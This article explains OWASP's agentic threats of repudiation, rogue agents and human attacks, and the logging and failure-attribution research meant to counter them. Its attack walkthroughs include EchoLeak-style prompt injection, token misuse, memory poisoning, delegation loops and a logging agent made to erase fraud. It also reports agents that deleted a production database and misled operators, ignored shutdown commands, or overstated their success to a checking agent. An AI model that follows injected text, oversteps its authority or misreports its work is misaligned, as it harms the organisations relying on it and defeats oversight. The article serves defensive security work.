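# Repudiation, rogue agents and human attacks in multi-agent AI systems, and the accountability controls against them

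## What are repudiation, rogue agents and human attacks in a multi-agent system?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools, such as a database, an e-mail account or a payment system. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages, hand each other tasks or share memory. Splitting work among agents creates some security problems and worsens others, including repudiation, rogue agents and human attacks. Repudiation occurs when nobody can trace an agent's action, or when the people involved can deny it because no evidence proves who took it. A rogue agent is one that acts outside its authority. In a human attack on a multi-agent system, a person exploits the way agents rely on one another to obtain something that the system as a whole should have refused.

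The names come from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit organisation best known for its ranked lists of software weaknesses. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) catalogues seventeen threats, including repudiation (T8), rogue agents (T13) and human attacks (T14). The December 2025 text is version 1.1, which OWASP (2025) described as a minor update to match its new top-ten list for agents. Untraceable actions, which fall under T8, can occur with a single agent and get worse with several. Rogue agents and human attacks, in OWASP's sense, occur only in multi-agent systems.

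On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on adopting agents. CISA (2026) listed accountability gaps among the new risks, along with emergent behaviours and privilege escalation (gaining access rights beyond one's own). According to *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, this was the five countries' first cybersecurity guidance specifically about agents.

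### How agents come to rely on one another

One of OWASP's worked cases is an agent that handles employees' expense claims. An employee uploads a receipt. The program that calls the language model gives it the receipt, a standing set of instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and the inputs for it, for instance to look something up in the company's travel policy. The program runs the lookup, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final decision. Memory lets the agent carry information between steps or between sessions.

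When one agent is not enough, designers add an orchestrator, which is an agent or ordinary program that assigns tasks to the other agents and collects their results. In OWASP's example from software operations, one agent plans a deployment, another monitors performance and a third reverses the change if something goes wrong. In an expense system, the orchestrator might send the receipt to a reading agent, the extracted figures to a policy-checking agent and the approved sum to a payment agent.

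The payment agent needs both a task and the authority to move money, usually in the form of a credential that the bank's system accepts. Delegation means handing over a task together with the authority to carry it out. A delegation chain is the sequence of parties through which the authority passed, in this case from the employee to the orchestrator to the payment agent.

Engineers say that one agent trusts another when it acts on the other's output without checking it. The payment agent receives a message that the claim has passed and that it should pay £400. It has not processed the receipt and may have no way to find out what the employee originally asked for. Some of this trust is deliberate, because there would be little point in dividing the work if every agent repeated the previous agent's checks.

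An agent can also gain authority that nobody meant to give it. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that holds a powerful access token for GitHub, a service that stores software code. During a handover, the token leaks to an orchestrating agent with far fewer rights. An attacker then sends the orchestrating agent a crafted request that causes it to delete a private code repository or make the repository public. Security engineers call the orchestrating agent a confused deputy, a program tricked into using authority that the attacker does not have.

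Shared memory creates the same dependence without any message. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker plants a false refund policy in the memory that a company's customer-service agents share. Every agent that later looks up the refund rules correctly applies the false policy it finds, and the company loses money.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it should work on as text, and nothing in the text reliably separates the two. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction.

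Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, illustrates it with a variant of EchoLeak, a real exploit of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker sends an e-mail into a company with a hidden instruction to reply with the full conversation and the earlier attachments. Later an employee makes a routine request for the assistant to summarise the thread. The assistant treats the hidden instruction as part of its task and sends the old e-mails and attachments to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

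This is indirect injection, because the text arrived inside material that the agent was processing. In direct injection, the attacker types the instruction to the agent. Indirect injection has more routes in a multi-agent system, because one agent's output is the next agent's input. Sotiropoulos includes other agents' output among the places where attackers hide new goals.

### Repudiation before agents

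Repudiation is much older than language models. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, a memo for Microsoft's product teams, sorted threats to software into six categories whose initials spell STRIDE:

- spoofing, or pretending to be another user or system;
- tampering with data;
- repudiation (the memo has "repudiability");
- information disclosure;
- denial of service, or making a system unusable for its legitimate users;
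- elevation of privilege.

Microsoft's *The STRIDE Threat Model* (2005) defines repudiation as a user's denial of an action when nobody else can prove otherwise. The remedy it describes is a signed delivery receipt, since a customer who signed for a parcel cannot credibly claim that it never came. The corresponding property of a system is called non-repudiation. One definition in the *non-repudiation* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary requires evidence of origin that a third party can verify. In practice, this means a digital signature made with a key that only the signer holds.

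A denial can also be true. Rose-Hulman's *STRIDE*, a teaching handout based on Shostack's book, makes this point and tells designers to ask what evidence they have. Agents make honest denials much more common. In OWASP's model of an office assistant, an attacker uses prompt injection to make the assistant corrupt customer records while it acts under the user's identity. A log that records only account names will then attribute the changes to the user and be evidence against her when she truthfully denies making them.

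Existing rules only partly cover this. The federal non-repudiation requirement, which FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability* reproduces for companies that sell cloud services to the US government, already extends to a process acting on behalf of an individual. But proving that a process ran on someone's behalf doesn't establish that the person asked for what it did.

### The three classes in OWASP's text

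OWASP's full name for T8 is "Repudiation and Untraceability". It covers actions by agents that nobody can trace or account for because the logging is insufficient or the decision-making is opaque. The definition does not mention denial. In one scenario, an attacker exploits weaknesses in the logging of an AI-driven financial system so that the records of unauthorised transactions are incomplete or missing. In another, the logging fails without an attacker, and a company in a regulated industry cannot show whether its agent's decisions complied with the rules.

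Extending repudiation from denial to untraceability is only partly new. In 1999, Kohnfelder and Garg had already included untraced actions, evasion of logging and tampering with the security log under repudiability. OWASP adds that agents themselves make tracing harder because they follow multiple paths of reasoning and execution, often in parallel, which an investigator has to piece together afterwards.

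T13, "Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems", covers malicious or compromised agents that operate outside normal monitoring and take unauthorised actions or leak data. An adversary may plant such an agent or corrupt one that the organisation installed. OWASP includes "infectious backdoors", where one compromised agent passes malicious logic to others through its outputs. In a simpler scenario, a rogue agent impersonates the agent that approves payments. The other agents accept its messages, and fraudulent transactions go through without the usual checks.

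Many people use "rogue agent" more broadly, for any agent that acts outside its authority, even if nobody attacked it. OWASP's catalogue places agents that go rogue without an attack mainly under T7, "Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors". Sotiropoulos uses the broader sense, giving the example of a coding agent at the software company Replit that invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then produced misleading answers about it. The broader sense is more useful for choosing controls, because the damage to the database is the same whether or not an attacker started the process.

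T14, "Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems", concerns people who exploit delegation, trust relationships and task dependencies between agents to bypass controls, gain privileges or disrupt work. They may inject deceptive tasks, change priorities or overload agents with assignments. In OWASP's clearest scenario, the delegation loop, an attacker sends a request back and forth between agents that depend on each other, escalating it each time, until the system grants elevated access on the assumption that an earlier step validated the request. Each agent could pass an inspection on its own, because none has to be malicious or compromised and the fault lies in what they assume about each other.

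One event can still fall under all three classes. Suppose a fraudster submits an expense claim with hidden instructions in the attached invoice. The agent that reads invoices follows them and reports a large claim as verified. The payment agent relies on that report and pays. The instructions also reach the agent that maintains the log, which deletes the transaction. The fraudster exploiting the payment agent's reliance on the report is a human attack (T14), the corrupted reading agent is a rogue agent (T13), and the missing log entry is repudiation (T8). This example combines parts of OWASP's expense case, which includes injected documents that lead to unverified approvals and a logging agent that an attacker manipulates into erasing fraud.

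OWASP does not separate these classes sharply. Its expense case lists T8 and T13 but not T14, yet describes the T13 risk as an attacker exploiting trust relationships between agents to escalate privileges, which is nearly OWASP's definition of T14. The overlap is tolerable if readers treat the classes as describing different parts of an event: how a person got in, what an agent then did, and what evidence remained. An organisation that files the invoice fraud under T13 alone may fix the reading agent but leave the log as easy to erase as before.

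### Accountability controls and their five effects

An accountability control records actions, protects the record, or ties an action to an identified agent and a responsible person. Examples include logging every tool call and giving each agent its own identity instead of a shared account. NIST defines accountability as the property that lets an investigator trace an entity's actions uniquely to that entity.

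For agents, the audit trail has to extend to whoever gave the agent its authority. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, an older US manual, already called for records detailed enough to identify the individual or process that acted, or the one it acted for. How to do this for agents is still an open question. NIST (2026) published a concept paper in February that invited comments on topics including the auditing and non-repudiation of agents. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the aim as tracing an action to the agent's identity, and then to the human authority that delegated the permission.

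According to NIST's glossary, accountability supports non-repudiation, deterrence, fault isolation, intrusion detection and prevention, recovery and legal action. For judging a control against the three threats, these purposes can be grouped into five effects.

- Preventing: the control stops the action before it happens. If the bank's system refuses any payment above £500 from the payment agent, the agent cannot pay out £5,000, whatever text reaches it.
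- Detecting: the control brings the action to someone's notice, while it is going on or afterwards.
- Containing: the control limits how far the harm spreads, for example by cutting a suspect agent off from the network and from shared memory.
- Attributing: the control establishes which agent, and which person or organisation behind it, caused the action.
- Deterring: the control leads someone to refrain, because they expect to answer for what they do.

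A control can be effective for one purpose and useless for another. The £500 limit prevents large thefts and caps the loss from each payment, but it provides no evidence of who wrote the hidden instructions.

Logging is the most familiar accountability control, but by itself it does not stop an action, because the program records the action as it happens or afterwards. NIST's *Audit Trails* (1997) explains that access controls limit who may use a resource but cannot keep employees from misusing resources they legitimately need, so an organisation also examines records of what they did. In its example, a clerk in a personnel office prints far more records than the average user, possibly to sell them, and the log reveals the pattern after the printing. An agent that follows an injected instruction is much like the clerk, because it often stays within the permissions its job requires.

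Someone or something has to read a log for it to help detect a problem. NIST warned that even the best audit trail is of limited value without timely review, and that people can almost never review the records of a large multi-user system by hand in real time. Manual review is even harder when agents produce thousands of entries an hour. Software can read the log instead, and if it can also suspend an agent, it can use the log to decide when to do so. The suspension, rather than the log, then prevents the next payment.

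Deterrence is the only way a log might stop an action without anybody reading it in time. NIST argued that users are less likely to try to circumvent security policy if they know a log will record their actions. This argument concerns people whom an employer can identify and discipline. It applies reasonably well to an employee who misuses an agent under her own name, but much less well to an outsider who sends a poisoned invoice from a throwaway address. It also assumes that the record survives, and a fraudster who can get a logging agent to erase the entry has little reason to fear it.

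## Do the threat lists agree on these three classes?

Organisations often choose controls by working through a published list of threats, and these lists only partly agree on repudiation, rogue agents and human attacks. OWASP's two main lists both include rogue agents but differ on whether an agent can go rogue without an attacker. Some lists give human attacks on multi-agent systems their own entry, while others spread the same material over several entries. Repudiation is the easiest of the three to overlook, because it is among OWASP's seventeen threats but has no entry in the top-ten list OWASP released the same month.

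### Where each list puts the three classes

An analyst using OWASP's catalogue of seventeen threats works through six questions about a system. Repudiation comes under the question of whether the agent works out its own steps, while rogue agents and human attacks come under whether several agents interact. The threats are numbered T1 to T17, but the numbers don't rank them.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, instead sorts threats by where they arise in a system. Its method, MAESTRO, has seven layers, which OWASP's *AIVSS Scoring System* lists as foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. One event can touch several layers. An agent that impersonates the payment agent fits best in the ecosystem layer, but the missing log entry that hides it belongs to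 evaluation and observability, so an analyst who works layer by layer has to connect the two.

OWASP chose not to organise its catalogue this way. It argued that formal methods can put off newcomers, and that MAESTRO also covers traditional software and machine-learning threats, while the catalogue deals only with agents. OWASP's separate guide to threat modelling for multi-agent systems does use MAESTRO's layers, according to *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025).

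According to OWASP, Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes in agentic systems references OWASP's catalogue. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups.

OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, after work with more than 100 experts. Its entry for rogue agents, ASI10, covers the subject of T13. Repudiation (T8) has a less obvious successor. Adversa AI, a security company, reports that OWASP maps T8 to ASI08, "Cascading Failures", together with T5, which concerns false information that spreads and grows. Repudiation is relevant to cascades because an investigator who cannot trace a chain of agents cannot find where a fault began. But an agent can also make an untraceable payment without causing a cascade. A company that worked only from the Top 10 could therefore contain cascades well but never check whether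 it can prove from its logs who acted.

T14 has no single successor either. Going by the definitions in Sotiropoulos's slides, the closest matches are ASI03, which includes privilege escalation through delegation, and ASI07, which covers forged, altered or replayed messages between agents.

The *AIVSS Scoring System* contains another OWASP list, of ten "core security risks", which reverses the pattern. It has entries for untraceability and multi-agent exploitation but not for rogue agents. Under tool misuse, it includes a scenario in which a "rogue trading agent" misreads a prompt, makes unauthorised high-risk trades and ignores commands to shut down.

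| Class | Seventeen threats | Top 10 for Agentic Applications | AIVSS core risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repudiation | T8 | No entry; mapped to ASI08, according to Adversa AI | Agent Untraceability (9th) |
| Rogue agents | T13, with misaligned agents in T7 | ASI10 | No entry |
| Human attacks | T14 | No entry; closest are ASI03 and ASI07 | Agent Orchestration and Multi-Agent Exploitation (4th) |

### Does a rogue agent need an attacker?

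OWASP doesn't consistently apply the obvious distinction between rogue agents (T13) and misaligned ones (T7), which is whether anyone attacked the agent. Its summary of T7 describes strategies that arise without direct malicious input, but its longer description begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection.

OWASP has classified the Replit case, in which a coding agent deleted a production database, in two ways. Its catalogue lists the case under supply chain attacks (T17), although the catalogue's account mentions no tampered component. OWASP's announcement of the Top 10 used the same case to illustrate rogue agents (ASI10). Depending on which label it saw, a team would check where its software came from or watch how its agents behave. The first cause the catalogue gives is poor separation between test and production systems, and keeping the agent away from the production database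 would have saved the data whichever label applies.

ASI10 is wider than T13. The short definition in Sotiropoulos's slides mentions only compromised or malicious agents, but his fuller explanation adds agents that become misaligned, for instance through gradual drift in behaviour. According to *OWASP ASI10*, a glossary entry by the vendor PointGuard AI, the category concerns how an agent acts once it diverges, whatever the cause. This suits monitoring, since an operator usually sees the behaviour before knowing the cause, but it is less helpful for repair. Removing a poisoned document may fix an agent that followed injected instructions, but an agent with a misaligned goal could repeat the behaviour on clean data.

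Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt identify a case that falls between the classes. In it, an agent that carries out tasks overstates its success to the agent that checks them, so that nobody reverses its work. The first agent has a valid role and no attacker has compromised it, so it is outside T13. T7 fits better, but none of OWASP's scenarios for T7 involves one agent deceiving another.

### Human attacks, poisoned messages and protocol flaws

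T14 is harder to distinguish from other threats, because two of them also concern what passes between agents. In communication poisoning (T12), an attacker feeds false information into the channels that agents use. In protocol abuse (T16), the attacker exploits flaws in standards such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, or Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents communicate with each other. A human attack under T14, such as the delegation loop, can succeed even if every message is genuine and every protocol works as designed.

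OWASP's scenarios overlap more than these definitions suggest. In T12, an attacker forges consensus messages and exploits weak authentication to gain unauthorised access. In T14, an attacker also gains unauthorised access, by compromising the agents that verify identity so that one falsely vouches for another. In one T16 scenario, a malicious agent manipulates an A2A exchange to approve the deletion of data without the user's consent, which would fit T13 equally well. In one T13 scenario, a rogue agent sends a fraudulent payment through several low-privilege agents, using their fragmented approvals to avoid a manual check. This is the T14 technique, used by an agent instead of a human attacker.

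It is more useful to separate them by what a fix would have to change. Message authentication lets an agent reject a forged message, and a corrected implementation closes a protocol flaw. Neither stops a delegation loop, because the messages in it really do come from their stated senders. Stopping the loop requires a rule about which agent must check a request and what each agent may delegate. OWASP recommends some form of authentication for T12, T14 and T16, so a team could easily install it and believe it had dealt with all three.

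### Missing records and false names

Repudiation (T8) is closely related to identity spoofing (T9), in which an attacker acts as another user or agent. In one of OWASP's T9 scenarios, the attacker exploits weak authentication to carry out sensitive actions under another user's identity, leaving that user liable. The log may be complete, unlike in most T8 cases, but it records the wrong person as responsible.

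Attackers can steal agents' identities in the same way. In another T9 scenario, an attacker finds an agent's long-lived access token in badly configured cloud storage and can then use company services as that agent until somebody revokes or replaces the token. Every log entry for the attacker's actions names a real, registered agent that didn't take them.

The distinction matters because the remedy for T8 can make a T9 case worse. OWASP recommends cryptographically signed, immutable logs for T8. If an entry records a false name, the log preserves it, and the signature may make it more convincing.

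The distinction between an attack's method and its consequences helps to explain why some threat lists omit repudiation. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) treats "oversight and accountability" as a property that an attack can violate, alongside confidentiality and availability. On this view, untraceability is a consequence that many different attacks can have, so a list organised by method of attack has no natural place for it, even if it is present in half the cases.

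### Three tests of the lists

Researchers have examined the lists in three different ways. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt made a conceptual comparison, judging whether OWASP's multi-agent guide covered kinds of failure taken from research on multi-agent systems. Of the 17 classes they proposed, they marked ten as not covered and seven as partly covered. One of the ten is "unsafe delegation escalation", where a checking agent inherits permission to execute tasks. Another is an attack that splits a forbidden job among agents with different safeguards, where each agent complies with its own rules. They note that this attack makes attribution difficult, so it bears on repudiation as well as on human attacks.

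The paper includes no experiments, and its table shows gaps in only one OWASP guide. For example, OWASP's catalogue of seventeen threats explicitly describes false information that spreads from agent to agent, although the paper says OWASP treats hallucinations (confident false statements by a model) as isolated events. The catalogue also covers inherited permissions, under T3. Several of the paper's proposed classes, such as agents that learn to satisfy a flawed performance measure, are quality failures that become security problems only in some settings.

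Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) attempted a numerical comparison in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, a response to a NIST request for information. They wrote a technical description of multi-agent systems and prompted a generative AI model to look for threats in each part of it. A certified specialist then reviewed the model's list of about 1,700 candidates. The final taxonomy has 193 main threats in nine categories, and they scored 16 security frameworks against every threat on a three-point scale.

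OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the group behind the seventeen threats, came first with 65.3% coverage, but Nguyen and colleagues report that no framework achieved majority coverage of any category. Both results can be true if the percentage is an average score rather than a share of threats. On a scale from one to three, 65.3% of the maximum is an average of 1.96, just below the 2 that the researchers set as the minimum they expected. A framework with the lowest score on every threat would then still get 33%.

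Across all frameworks, the lowest-scoring categories were non-determinism (the same input can lead an agent to act differently), which averaged 1.231, and data leakage, which averaged 1.340. The categories closest to the three classes here are identity and provenance, trust exploitation, and timing and monitoring. But the 65.3% covers all nine categories together, so it can't be used to judge how well OWASP handles repudiation. The reference list is also open to question. The scores measure how far each framework overlaps with threats that a model proposed, and some of these are very specific, such as hijacked keyboard shortcuts on an approval screen.

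Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies from 2022 to 2026 to find which threats anyone had demonstrated, and sorted the threats into 32 families. They then selected 22 studies that carried out a concrete attack on an agent and published code, prompts, data or evaluation scripts that others could inspect. Sixteen of these tested single agents and only six tested multi-agent systems. Seven of the 22 studies tested a defence.

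The demonstrated attacks were mostly prompt injection, jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safety restrictions), memory poisoning and attacks through tools. Some multi-agent experiments covered malicious agents and manipulated messages, so T13 and threats close to T14 have some support, but repudiation has much less. The nearest match among the 22 is the study of the LAAF framework, which includes "trace manipulation" among its attacks, but it tested single agents. Baek and colleagues caution that they excluded experiments without public materials, so a gap in their table does not prove that nobody has done the work.

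They also distinguish three degrees of success that many experiments report under the same name. An attack may change what the model writes, change what the agent decides to do, or cause a verified change in an outside system. With a fraudulent payment, money has moved only in the third case.

### What a list can show about frequency and severity

These lists show that informed people consider a threat possible and worth attention, but they do not establish how often it occurs. Saying that rogue agents are more common than human attacks would require knowing how many multi-agent systems were running and how many had suffered each failure. OWASP orders the AIVSS list by expert assessment of severity, so untraceability's ninth place reflects the contributors' judgement rather than recorded losses.

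Incidents are firmer evidence, but they are unevenly spread across the entries. When OWASP announced the Top 10, it wrote that the entries were not theoretical risks, and it named a specific incident or exploit for six of them, including Replit for rogue agents. The four without one include ASI03, ASI07 and ASI08, the entries closest to human attacks and repudiation. Sotiropoulos's slides illustrate these with generic examples, such as a detection agent that mistakes harmless traffic for an attack and sets off a series of shutdowns.

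Even a careful count of incidents would probably understate repudiation more than the other two classes, because someone has to trace an action to an agent before it can be listed as an agent incident, and repudiation involves actions that can't be traced.

Severity also varies with the design of the system. Baek and colleagues compare AiTM, an attack that intercepts messages between agents, with MAMA, a test of whether one agent can extract personal data that another holds. Agents connected in a chain were particularly vulnerable to AiTM, but chains were generally among the arrangements that leaked less in MAMA. The experiments gave the attacker different powers and measured different harms, so neither shows that chains are safe or unsafe in general. Any single severity score for rogue agents needs the same caution, because T13 covers both an agent that can only read the travel policy and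 one that can move money. An organisation has to work out from its own agents' permissions how much damage each could do.

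## How do agents' actions become untraceable or deniable?

An agent's action can become untraceable or deniable in three ways. The system may never have recorded it, someone may have altered or deleted the record, or the record may be intact but not show who caused the action. OWASP's description of repudiation (T8) is broad enough to cover all three, but they need different remedies. For example, protecting a log against tampering does not help trace a payment that was never logged.

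### Missing, altered and inconclusive records

In one of OWASP's T8 scenarios, an attacker crafts interactions that make a security agent act with minimal or obscured logging, so investigators can't later reconstruct the events or identify the unauthorised access. The attacker can do this by finding an action that the developers did not think to log, without breaking into the log itself. In the expense system, the developers might log every payment but not changes to a supplier's bank details. If an attacker got an agent to change those details, the log would show only a normal payment to a known supplier.

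Records can also be missing without an attacker, as in OWASP's compliance scenario, where a regulated company's logging fails. In the financial scenario, an attacker manipulates the records. An investigator may see the same gap in both cases, but the remedies differ. A tamper-evident log would reveal that an entry was later changed or deleted, but not that an attacker kept a transaction out of the log from the start.

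OWASP's definition of T8 includes a lack of transparency in decision-making, but none of the three scenarios describes an intact record that lacks the information an investigator needs. As a variation on the compliance scenario, suppose a bank's agent rejects a loan application and the log correctly records the time, the agent and the decision. To tell whether the rejection complied with the rules, an auditor would also need to know what information the agent had about the applicant and which version of the lending policy it applied.

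An inconclusive record also lets the parties deny responsibility. After a fraudulent payment, the employee can say she never asked for it, the team running the payment agent can say the agent acted on a valid approval, and the supplier of the reading agent can say someone gave it a misleading document. All three statements may be true. If several agents share one account, the log may not show which of them made the payment.

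### What several agents add

When agents work in parallel, the order of events does not reliably show what caused what. Suppose the orchestrator sends a claim to a policy-checking agent and a duplicate-checking agent at the same time, and the payment agent pays one second after both have replied. The timestamps do not show whether the payment agent used one reply, both or neither. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticises logs that contain only agents' outputs because they preserve the order of events but omit the information each agent had when it acted.

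Summaries can also drop the source of a claim. An agent that reads invoices might report "supplier verified" when its only evidence was a sentence in the supplier's own invoice. The payment agent receives the report without the invoice, and an investigator who reads only the messages between agents can't tell whether the report was based on a real check.

People who supervise agents also work from summaries. Nguyen and colleagues describe an approval screen on which "Schedule follow-up emails" summarizes five tool calls, including a query of 50,000 customer records. When one agent's work triggers another's, no single screen shows the whole chain. These cases are hypothetical, so they illustrate how supervisors could miss steps but don't measure how often this happens.

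An entry in shared memory can affect agents' actions weeks after it was written. In the case of the false refund policy, the log of each refund would look normal. It would not show who wrote the policy into memory, because that happened in an earlier session, perhaps through another agent. OWASP recommends memory snapshots for forensic analysis. These would show roughly when the false policy appeared, but investigators would need a record of every write to memory to identify its author.

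Even a complete record may show that several agents contributed to the same harm. Suppose the reading agent reports a false total, the policy-checking agent does not compare it with the receipt, and the orchestrator skips the manager's approval. If any one of them had acted correctly, the company would have kept its money. Each error is a cause of the loss, so more logging would not identify a single cause.

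### What a useful record contains

To reconstruct an action, an investigator needs to know what the agent did, what information it acted on and where its authority came from. Seven fields cover most of this.

| Field | What it can settle in the expense case |
|---|---|
| Time and place in the sequence | Whether the policy check finished before the payment |
| Agent and model version | Which agent paid, and whether it had recently changed |
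| Input and its source | Whether "supplier verified" came from a check or from the invoice |
| Delegating party | Who gave the payment agent the task and the authority |
| Tool call and its arguments | Which payee and sum the agent requested |
| Permission decision | Which rule or person allowed the payment |
| Result | Whether the bank actually moved the money |

Chen and colleagues measured how much some of these fields matter. They built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. For each step, it stores the agent's identity, its complete input and output, and any tool calls with their arguments and results. It also includes metadata on the agents' prompts and tools and the system's design. They then removed parts of the record and tested how well a language model could still identify the agent and step responsible for the failure.

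A model that could search the log identified the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30% when it had the full record and the correct answer to the original task. These figures fell to 56% and 19% without the agents' inputs, and to 54% and 17% without the metadata as well. Inputs therefore matter most for finding the exact step. This makes sense because an agent's output can look wrong even when the agent responded reasonably to bad information.

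Chen and colleagues also let the model rerun the system from a suspected step to test whether changing that step changed the result. This raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. Rerunning also requires the original configuration, which is one reason to record the model version.

TraceElephant's schema suits its purpose of debugging, but the fields Chen and colleagues describe do not include the delegating party or the permission decision. A company that copied the schema could look for the step where a payment went wrong but might be unable to show who authorised the agent to make it.

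### Logging in deployed agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 30 prominent deployed agents as of 31 December 2025, found that ten provided detailed traces of the agent's actions with its visible reasoning, while six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve had no usage monitoring or only notified users who had reached a usage limit. For many of the agents sold to businesses, it was unclear from public information whether customers could monitor individual runs.

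These figures measure documentation, so they could understate or overstate how much the products log. Staufer and colleagues used public information and did not test the products, and developers commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries. Some companies may keep good logs without describing them publicly. But a trace shown on a user's screen is not necessarily stored, and visible reasoning is a poor substitute for a record of the model's inputs. Chen and colleagues argue that the important gap in existing logs is the lack of a record of what information each model received, whether or not the logs include its written reasoning.

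Websites keep their own logs of agents' visits, which could be useful because the agents' operators do not control them. But only seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifiers and network addresses that let a website recognise them. Six present themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser, so their visits would look human in the website's log.

The evidence may also be spread over several companies. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, most agents run on a model from one of a few large developers with other software on top, and no single organisation has clear responsibility for the whole. The model's developer might hold the inputs, while the agent's builder holds the tool calls and the customer holds the permission decisions. An investigator would then need cooperation from all three to reconstruct one payment.

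### Can a model find the faulty agent and step?

Reading a log by hand is slow, and one run can exceed a hundred steps. Researchers have therefore tested whether a language model can identify from the log which agent and step were responsible for a failed run. This task is called automated failure attribution.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step. It contains 184 failed attempts to answer real-world questions that require web searches, files and several steps. Teams of agents that an algorithm assembled for each question produced 126 of the failures, with logs of at most ten steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five specialised agents, with logs of up to 130 steps.

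Three experts labelled each failure with the responsible agent and the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. This took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per log. The experts were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion, so the benchmark's correct answers are partly matters of judgement.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, search the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for identifying the agent, with an average score of 53.5%, while reading step by step was best for identifying the step, with an average of 14.2%. Random guessing would average about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so GPT-4o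 was barely better than chance at finding the step.

The methods were more useful in aggregate. Across the Magentic-One logs, all three correctly identified which agent made decisive errors most often. That could help an engineer decide which agent to improve, but it would not help someone investigate a particular payment.

Results had improved considerably by October 2026. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested EMFA, a method that traces an error through the log. EMFA starts at the step where the failure becomes visible, such as a wrong final answer. A language model identifies which earlier steps supplied information to which later ones, and EMFA follows these links backwards. It then moves forward through the same steps to mark where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where one of them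 corrected it. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat the same unsuccessful work. At most four candidates remain, and the model judges whether correcting each one would have rescued the run.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply prompted newer commercial models and got similar results. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Zhang and colleagues' results are from tests in which the model was not given the correct answer to the question.

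| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, Magentic-One logs | Step, Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole log (Zhang and colleagues) | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, step by step (Zhang and colleagues) | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| EMFA with GPT-4o (Liao and colleagues) | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted (Zheng and colleagues) | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
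| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted (Zheng and colleagues) | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted (Zheng and colleagues) | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

The table supports a large improvement since 2025 in finding the step, to about half of the steps in short logs and a third or slightly more in long ones, but small differences between results mean little. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in finding the step is one log out of 28 on the Magentic-One logs, and EMFA's lead over the previous best method on those logs is two out of 58. Zheng and colleagues' results are not directly comparable with EMFA's, because their percentages are consistent with samples of 63 short logs and 28 Magentic-One logs, about half of the benchmark.

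It is less clear where further improvement will come from. EMFA performed worse with three newer open-weight models than with GPT-4o, possibly because its instructions fit GPT-4o best. Liao and colleagues did not test it with the models that Zheng and colleagues prompted. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models often encode the information needed to find the faulty step but do not express it in their answers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to identify that step. With a small Qwen model on the short logs, the probe was right in 47.6% of cases, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. But because the probe was trained on labelled examples, some of its advantage may come from patterns in the benchmark, such as where errors tend to occur in a log.

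Attacks might not follow the patterns seen in ordinary failures. Chen and colleagues found that failures in Magentic-One were concentrated in the early steps, and the method in *StepFinder* (2026) gives early steps more weight. That is sensible for debugging a system whose planning often goes wrong, but an attacker may put the harmful instruction in a document that an agent opens near the end.

### Why the decisive error is not the same as blame

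Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned a failed run into a successful one. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected and the later actions adjusted to fit. The decisive error is the earliest mistake for which $Z(\tau) = 1$ and $Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$.

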